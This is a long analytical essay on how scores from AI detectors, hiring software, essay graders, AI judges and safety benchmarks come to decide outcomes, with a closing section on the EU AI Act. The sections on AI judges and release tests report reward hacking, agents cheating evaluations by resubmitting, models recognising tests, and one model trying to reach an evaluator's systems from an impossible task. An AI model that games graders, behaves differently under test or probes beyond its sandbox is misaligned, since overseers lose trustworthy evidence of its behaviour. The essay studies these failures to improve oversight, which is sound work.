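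In England and Wales, students can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. The university said the student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but according to the interview transcript, the student had mentioned only using Google to find synonyms. The OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion but told the university to reconsider the case. The university hadn't asked for notes and drafts, as its own procedures required, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

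In another OIA case, a panel considered more than the detector result and compared an autistic student's essay with their earlier work, but didn't share all of that evidence with the student. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and cleared the student. Under the OIA's guidance, *Casework note*, the university has the burden of proof and should give students all relevant evidence, including detector reports. Adelphi's default instead left the student to disprove the accusation.

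### How often detectors are wrong

Much of the concern that AI detectors wrongly flag non-native speakers goes back to 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of those essays as AI-written, but they flagged very few essays by American eighth-graders. Many early detectors measured how predictable a text's wording was, so writing with a limited vocabulary could look machine-made.

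Newer detectors do much better on writing done without AI. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme, and it flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. They found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites substantial research showing that detectors do wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, so this bias may depend on the detector and its age.

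*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports another test, in which neither GPTZero nor its competitor Pangram flagged any of 200 human texts. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 150.

Writing edited by AI is harder to judge. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after an AI model had lightly edited them, GPTZero flagged 38% and Pangram 64%. Whether those flags are false positives depends on a university's rules, which may allow students to correct their grammar with AI. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been disguised with software, so a student who used AI only to correct her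 grammar could be more likely to be flagged than one who disguised AI-written work.

These three tests didn't cover Turnitin, the detector used in most of the misconduct cases above. Turnitin has said its false positive rate is below 1% for documents it marks as at least 20% AI-written.

Universities can't solve the problem just by dropping detectors, because readers may still mark down essays they suspect are AI-written, and the applicant then has no detector report to dispute. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI but didn't screen applications with a detector. Its applicants were still about 2.6 percentage points less likely to get in for each AI-written essay they submitted, compared with similar applicants whose essays were equally good. In an experiment, the programme's admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. GPTZero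 didn't classify about a third of the essays they suspected as AI-generated.

### Hiring lists that nobody finishes

Hiring software can reject applicants just by ranking them low. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which the average job attracted 2,404 applications. Recruiters spend a median of 31 seconds on a résumé, according to research cited in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), so reading all of them would take nearly 21 hours. A recruiter who has three hours and starts at the top of a ranked list will read about 350. The ranking has in effect rejected the other 2,050 or so, although nobody chose a threshold.

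This hidden cutoff also changes with the number of applicants. An applicant ranked 300th has her application read, but if twice as many similar people apply, she falls to about 600th and her application isn't read, even though her score is the same.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and for each job a model compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing that job. Applications that scored below 0.5, an average of 42%, received a "do not recommend" label. Employers made the final decision, but hiring managers were unlikely to look at applications with this label, so the researchers treated it as a rejection. They had no data on the employers' decisions. Earlier work found that where fewer people apply, recruiters sometimes shortlist 18% to 31%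 of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking.

Across all jobs, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. This passes a common US test for discrimination because the lower rate is more than four-fifths of the higher one. But when the researchers examined each job separately, about 11% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants.

An applicant rejected by one employer is less likely to get a better result from the next when both screen applicants with models from the same vendor. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received "do not recommend" every time, more than chance would predict, though some may have applied for jobs that didn't suit them. In a simulation, every applicant was recommended by at least one of the vendor's models.

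### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated advancing and rejecting candidates to its software, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Mobley mainly argues disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages older applicants and other protected groups whether or not anyone intended it to.

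In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age discrimination claim together. Workday had argued that it doesn't "recommend" anyone, because its software can't reject an applicant without the employer's involvement. Lin answered that Mobley's theory only requires the software to take part in the decision. One Workday tool labels an applicant's skills as a strong, good, fair or low match for the job, and she thought a "low" label could count as being denied a recommendation. She left open whether anything less than "strong" would also count.

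Workday says in *Demystifying AI in Hiring* that its AI doesn't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. A spokesperson repeated this in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, after Lin allowed further claims to go ahead in June 2026.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for a nationwide class action and to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

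The comparison between employers is a rough test of whether the scores influenced decisions, and its result would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs if it held up for applicants in general. But people joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so rejections would be common in both groups. Comparing outcomes for all applicants before and after an employer turned the feature on would be more informative.

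Employers' control over the software also doesn't show that they considered each applicant. An employer that reads only the "strong" matches has decided how to use the score, but it hasn't looked at applicants scored "low".

### Essays marked by machine

Isley and colleagues also had a language model grade the admissions essays on seven qualities, such as grammar, clarity and voice. They combined the grades into a score that matched admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible, and this score correlated at 0.70 with those ratings. That was good enough for their purpose of finding out whether essays had improved on average since ChatGPT appeared.

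An AI grader that is adequate for lower-stakes uses would be less adequate for failing someone. Suppose an exam board fails the lowest 20% of 1,000 essays, so that a human marker and the machine would each fail 200. If their marks both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.70, they will agree on only about 113 of those essays, and the machine will fail about 87 that the human would have passed. Human markers disagree with each other too, so the board would need to know how many results a second human would change.

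In 2024 Tamara Tate and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave school essays the same mark as a human on a six-point scale about 40% of the time, while two humans agreed about 50% of the time. Researchers at the testing company ETS found that, on average, GPT-4o marked essays nearly a point lower than people did. Correlation with human marks can't reveal this error, because subtracting a point from every essay leaves the ranking unchanged. But the lower marks would cause many more pupils to fail at a fixed pass mark. Current models are far more capable, so an exam board would have to repeat these tests before relying on either result.

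A machine's role in marking can be limited to monitoring. On the GRE, a US test for graduate admissions, a person and a program both mark each essay, and a second person marks it if they disagree. One of the EU AI Act's examples is a tool that checks a teacher's marks for inconsistencies.

The risk is greater when the machine's mark is final unless someone appeals. In the example above, if one in ten of the 87 wrongly failed pupils appeals, the board will correct about nine results and leave 78 wrong. It won't learn of the 87 essays the machine wrongly passed, because nobody appeals against a pass. The board could mistake the small number of appeals for proof of accuracy.

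Texas has used software to mark most written answers on its state tests since late 2023, with people re-marking about a quarter. Families or schools who want a new mark pay $50, which they get back if the score rises. In 2024 the Dallas school district asked for new marks on about 4,600 tests, and about 2,000 scores went up. Those scores would have stayed too low if the district hadn't asked. The district chose which tests to send, so these figures don't show the software's overall error rate. Massachusetts found a marking fault in 2025 only after a teacher noticed that her pupils' scores didn't match their essays. The fault had affected about 1,400 essays.

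### Account suspensions and age checks

Online platforms use detection software on too large a scale for people to review everything. YouTube's software normally flags many suspect videos for staff to check. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home in 2020, YouTube let the software remove more videos by itself. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, roughly twice as many as in the previous three months. Users appealed about 325,000 of these removals, and YouTube restored about 161,000 of the videos. That was half of those appealed, compared with a quarter in the earlier period.

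Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the overall error rate is unknown. But the higher success rate on appeal is what we would expect if the software was making mistakes that reviewers used to catch. YouTube limited the harm by, in effect, requiring stronger evidence for the more serious penalty. It mostly avoided giving users "strikes", which can lead to the loss of their whole channel, for videos that no person had reviewed.

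An appeal may not help even when the user has strong evidence. In 2021 Google's software flagged a photo that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler for a doctor, and Google closed his account. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022.

When a platform uses face analysis software to check whether someone is over 18, an estimate of the person's age decides whether they get access. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms, and the best was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photos. If that algorithm's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, it will judge about 30% of 20-year-olds to be under 18 and about 30% of 16-year-olds to be over 18.

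A platform can let in fewer children by requiring an estimated age of at least 25. About 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass, but the software would turn away about 90% of 20-year-olds. More accurate software would make both errors rarer, but any threshold above the legal age would still leave some young adults having to prove their age in another way. OpenAI takes a related approach with ChatGPT. Its software predicts from people's accounts and behaviour whether they are under 18, and restricts what ChatGPT will discuss with them if the prediction is uncertain. Adults can lift the restrictions by verifying their age, for example with a selfie. This is simple for most people, but they have to hand over more personal data to correct the software's mistake.

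### Seeing, contesting and testing the score

| System | Who sees the score | Who can contest it | Errors measured at the threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston's teacher scores | Teacher and district, but not the full calculation | Teacher, without the means to check it | No audit by the district |
| AI detectors | Instructor, and the student if the instructor shares it | Student, sometimes only after a finding | Yes for some detectors on human text, but less clear for edited text |
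| Hiring rankings | Employer, usually not the applicant | Few applicants, short of a lawsuit | Differences between groups, but rarely wrongly rejected applicants |
| Machine-marked essays | Pupil and school | Pupil or school, sometimes for a fee | Mostly overall agreement with human markers |
| Account and age checks | Platform, while the user sees only the restriction | User, through an appeal or proof of age | Average age errors and appeal results, but seldom the rate of wrongful restrictions |

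Hiring does worst on all three points. An applicant whose application nobody reads usually doesn't know she has a score, so she has no reason to dispute it, and the employer never finds out how well she would have done the job. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* describes a bias analysis of a tool that grades applicants from A to D. The analysis used applications for five types of job at Workday itself, in the New York area. Such an analysis can show whether men and women get different grades, but not whether the people with a D were poor candidates. To learn that, an employer would have to interview a random sample of them without telling the interviewers their grades.

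## AI evaluators that decide about other AI models

Language models also grade the work of other AI models. A developer testing a new chatbot may want grades for 100,000 answers, far more than its staff could read, so it has another model grade them. The developer can use the same AI judge to measure the chatbot's performance, reward it during training, or decide whether to approve the chatbot or one of its answers.

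### What each use demands of the judge

An AI judge's errors matter least when it is used for measurement. A judge that is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh can still give a good estimate of average quality, because its errors mostly cancel over 100,000 answers. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a judge that overrates long answers will favour the wordier of two chatbots, though it can still compare two that write at about the same length.

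In training, software adjusts the chatbot to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. If the judge overrates long answers, the chatbot learns to write them. Training also keeps producing new kinds of answer, so the judge has to be right about answers unlike any that the developer checked it on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. Training a model against a safety monitor can also weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch.

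When an AI judge decides which answers or models go forward, each decision has to be right on its own, because errors in other cases can't cancel out a mistake. The developer needs to know how often the judge is wrong near the threshold, which an average over 100,000 answers doesn't show.

### The best of 100 answers

Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If the developer has the judge mark 100 answers to estimate the chatbot's average quality, the judge's errors will typically shift the estimate by only about 0.1.

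Suppose the developer keeps only the answer with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The answer's true quality is therefore about 1.8.

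The judge was still useful, since a random answer would have had an average quality of 0. A perfect judge would have found one with a quality of about 2.5. But the score overstates the answer's likely quality. If the developer's rule is to publish only answers with a true quality of at least 3, an answer that scores 3.5 appears to pass easily, but it has only about a 4% chance of meeting the standard.

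A second judge with independent errors would give the winner about 1.8 on average, which would expose the problem. Asking the same judge again may not expose it, because a bias toward long answers would affect both scores.

### When harder selection makes answers worse

In this example, choosing from more answers always helps a little. The best-scoring of 10,000 answers would have a true quality of about 2.7. Real judges can do worse than this, as Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

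Researchers needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, so they used a large "gold-standard" model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller judges on its judgments, optimised a language model's answers to score well with the small judges, and checked the results with the gold-standard model. The small judges' scores kept rising, while the gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell.

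Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how hard they had optimised by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. If someone picks the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true quality then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the judge's errors catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 100,000 would give a gain almost 40% smaller. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on a judge's scores, followed a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β.

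The fall probably happens because the judge's errors are larger for some answers than for others. It learned from ordinary answers, and hard optimisation finds strange ones that it hasn't learned to judge.

The exact curves are specific to the models of 2022, but newer work finds the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate judge. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it. The study measured quality by asking GPT-4 which answers were better, so it used another AI judge as a substitute for true quality.

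Training a judge on more data increases the achievable gain only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. The paper also found that true quality scores could depart from a bell curve, particularly at the extremes. Calculations like the best-of-100 example are therefore least reliable for exceptional answers, which are the ones that selection picks.

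### Judging research proposals

Some AI companies hope to automate research on AI safety, and AI systems might then choose between projects as well as carry them out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

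The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so in 77%. Nearly all the other models scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. In November 2026 Sarah Wang published a rerun with newer models, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge of research.

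These figures are rough, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each model, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models couldn't search the web, so neither may have given a considered opinion.

Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and the instructions told judges to concentrate on how good the idea was, not on how well it answered the question. One fairly clear cause of the models' errors is that they paid too much attention to the question when they could see it. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5's accuracy was 69%.

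How Baig and colleagues selected the proposals may also have made the test harder for AI judges. For each question, an AI grader cut 80 candidates to 20, and an AI agent with some human guidance chose three of those. The researchers never saw the other 77. Because AI systems had already favored the three that remained, those proposals may differ mostly in ways that such systems miss. The 60% could therefore understate how well models judge unfiltered proposals. A laboratory that used one AI judge to make a shortlist and a similar one to pick the winner would have the same difficulty.

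Human judgment isn't a fully reliable standard here either. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% estimate applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because somebody had a clear preference, whereas a real funding decision would include many proposals on which experts disagree.

A better test is to run the experiments. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments, then had another system attempt all of them, including those ranked last. This avoids the selective labels problem described earlier. The models' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick, but Kanke couldn't show that they beat taking the first experiment the model wrote down. AI auditors judged which experiments were valuable, so the test still relied partly on AI opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) reports a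 better result for experiments with measurable outcomes, which the best model designed better than the expert baseline.

### Research with a measurable goal

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also chose problems with measurable outcomes. They asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

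The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, which inflates it for the same reason as in the best-of-100 example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and guarded against it with tests the agents never saw. They used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method in simulated conversations not used in the choice. It reduced almost every fault. By contrast, when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

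Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which amounts to picking the score with the most favorable random error.

In their experiment, an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before the evaluator would score it. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. A shorter test gives wider intervals, so it would let through more of the methods that cause damage. A company that used the same rule to decide whether to release a model could make the model more likely to pass by testing it less.

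frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can hand over tasks with a numerical goal fairly safely, but somebody still has to decide which numbers are worth improving. The agents in this experiment didn't choose their benchmarks.

### How a test becomes a release condition

Researchers often first use a benchmark to track progress. It becomes a release condition when a company defines a dangerous ability, chooses tests as proxies for it and attaches consequences to the results.

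OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to a model's capability level. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties protections to capability levels. At both companies, the test results are formally advisory.

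OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess whether the models had reached a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes function creep easier to spot, because outsiders can see if a test moves from one group to the other. Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. According to the LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra*, that model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in September.

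SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can become unfit for this kind of use. OpenAI introduced this set of 500 real programming problems in 2024, partly to track whether models could work autonomously, one of the risks in its framework. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

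Memorised problems make a model look more capable than it is, which might hold back a harmless model. Faulty checks make it look less capable, which is worse if the test is meant to detect danger. If the checks reject correct solutions to 10% of the problems, a model with perfect skill and no memorised answers scores 90%, so it would never reach a danger threshold of 95%.

The testing set-up can also determine whether a model meets a threshold. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning games of ARC-AGI-3 in a neutral set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Published figures can change too. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day. OpenAI said the changes made the figures its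 best estimate of how the available model performs. That may well be true, but if release had required a rate below 3%, Astra would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second.

Even a sound score may not support the decision a company bases on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. Safety tests have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and called for better probabilistic measures and a clearer account of what the tests can't measure. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely serious harm is, which the share of test questions passed doesn't measure.

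### Models that recognise a test

A safety test can support a release only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models for the government before release, has found this assumption harder to make. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

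This can make a clean result much weaker evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, and the tests resemble real use, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But suppose that in 960 of those tests the model considers that it might be in a test, and would therefore have behaved well whatever its usual habits. Then only the other 40 tests are informative, and 40 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

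The 96% doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved differently when it considered this possibility, because a model might recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else. OpenAI accepts a similar limit in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it added, six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The system card goes further and argues that some of GPT-6 Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign.

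Cheating adds to the uncertainty. UK AISI treats the cheating it detects in its evaluations as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some. In one case, it accidentally set an impossible cybersecurity task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems.

If tests before release are weak, companies have to rely more on monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats these as separate parts of oversight. They may be getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

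### Quiet drift and announced change

Inside a company, function creep might begin with a safety score that engineers check each week. They start dropping versions that score badly, and eventually people at the launch meeting treat a good score as clearance. This can happen without any change to the written policy, and leaders still sign the release. There is little public evidence of how often this happens, because companies rarely publish how they choose between versions of a model.

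In the United States, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's in October 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, whose staff publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These embedded assessors are monitors, and neither company has announced that they can stop a release. If a company began to treat their silence as approval, they would become part of the release decision without having agreed to it.

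The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also public but voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An audit of controls can establish that a company ran the tests its policy requires. Power's criticism of auditing suggests that companies may find this much easier to demonstrate than that the tests justify a release.

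Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is one of three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause others.

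None of this is function creep, since the power to block a model would come from a law that Congress had debated. But a regulator's approval doesn't make a test valid for deciding whether to block a model. A regulator that adopted the companies' existing tests would also inherit their errors, and it would need evidence that passing them predicts safe behaviour after release.

### The case for an imperfect gate

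Waiting for a good test could mean that companies release increasingly capable models while nothing blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a poor test stops six of them along with nine of the 90 safe ones. The test reduces the number of dangerous releases from 10 to four. Delaying nine safe models does harm, but a single dangerous release could easily do more.

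The gate can still do harm if people become less careful once a model passes. If monitoring after release catches half of the dangerous models in time, monitoring alone leaves five to cause harm, and monitoring combined with the test leaves two. If the company drops its monitoring because the test seems sufficient, four cause harm, and most of the test's benefit is lost. With a weaker test that stops only three of the 10, dropping the monitoring would leave seven, which is worse than the five left by monitoring with no test. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may also be good at evading monitors.

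It therefore makes sense for failing and passing a test to have different consequences. A failed test can be enough to hold a model back until somebody explains the result. A pass should count as one piece of evidence, with more weight if the company wrote the test after training and the model showed no sign of recognising it.

A recent outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a fix before release, although the test was imperfect. The biosecurity group SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported four days later that an early version with some of its external filters switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous biological requests. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one, and released the model on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the fix repaired a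 second layer of protection and may not have prevented any harm. The updated version was also tested on the same requests that had exposed the fault, and a new set would have given better evidence that it would refuse similar ones.

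## Laws that depend on the declared purpose

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly classifies a system before it is used, based on the purpose declared by its provider (the organisation that supplies it). This lets companies know their duties in advance, but function creep usually happens later, inside the organisation that uses the system (the deployer).

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

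The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Most of the scoring systems described so far would be high-risk only if their use is listed in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement.

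A system falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but it doesn't normally make a system high-risk.

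The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would stop providers from using vague descriptions to exploit the law's reliance on declared purpose. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would assume that it intends them. A disclaimer wouldn't help a provider whose advertising promotes the use it disclaims. The US Federal Trade Commission took the same approach to Filiquarian's criminal-records app. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

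This does little when an honest provider's customers change how they use its product. The European Commission considers a pronunciation app low-risk if it only gives pupils feedback. It considers a learning assistant high-risk if teachers also use its end-of-unit reports to decide grades. If a school starts counting the pronunciation app's scores towards pupils' final marks, the app has the same effect as the learning assistant, even though its provider never intended that.

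The list also has gaps. It includes systems that monitor students for cheating during tests, but the Commission's draft leaves out software that checks essays for plagiarism, because students have already handed in the work and are not being watched live. AI detectors would probably fall outside this entry for the same reason, even though a flag can start a misconduct case. If a university used a detector's score to set a mark, the detector might come under a separate entry on evaluating learning outcomes.

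### The four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if the system does one of four limited kinds of task. The provider assesses this itself. The table gives examples based on the Commission's draft.

| Exemption | Example that could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
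| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Finding unusual marks for a person to review | Proposing new marks |
| (d) A preparatory task | Looking up the legal rules that apply to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

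The European Commission wants providers to interpret all four narrowly, because an exempt system shouldn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Material influence sounds like the score influence defined earlier, but the provider has to judge it before the system is in use. The exemption doesn't require anyone to measure it afterwards, for example by hiding some flags at random.

Exemption (c) gives software the largest role, since its output can lead a person to change a decision. The Commission's draft therefore sets three limits. The human assessment must be complete before the software examines it. The software may only compare that assessment with earlier ones, and can't work out criteria from past decisions and propose a new result. Nobody may replace or alter the original assessment because of the software's output without "proper" human review, which the Commission describes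 as "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the software's flag, and the software must give some information about the discrepancy, so a red mark beside a benefits claim wouldn't be enough on its own.

### Profiling, combined systems and human reviewers

A system that profiles people can't qualify for any of the exemptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her work performance, economic situation or behaviour. The hypothetical benefits tool would probably meet this definition, because it uses each claimant's income records to predict whether her claim is wrong. If so, it would be high-risk from the day the office used it to flag claims, and later changes to its role wouldn't affect its classification.

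The European Commission doesn't apply this rule consistently in its own examples. In one, the supervisor of an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports whether her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this as an improvement to completed human work. But evaluating a student's behaviour from her personal data looks like profiling. The supervisor has also completed little beyond forming a suspicion, and a report that seems to confirm it could easily sway what happens next.

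A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. The Commission would classify the parts as a single system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A separate component can keep its exemption only if its output doesn't materially influence the decision.

A provider also cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to approve its output. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is limited, for example to preparing a file. This is an advantage over rules that an agency can avoid by adding a nominal reviewer.

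Some of the European Commission's examples seem to depend on practice as well as declared purpose. The Commission classifies a ride-hailing platform's pay system as high-risk and notes that human oversight exists formally but "appeals rarely alter outcomes". In another example, officials could change an AI system's assignment of teachers and doctors to posts, but in practice they rely on it. An organisation that builds a system for its own use may know how often its staff overrule it, but a company selling software to hundreds of schools can't know how often each school will do so.

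### From checking marks to appraising teachers

One example of exemption (c) in the Act's preamble is a tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Suppose a company sells such a tool to schools, and one school gradually gives it more to do.

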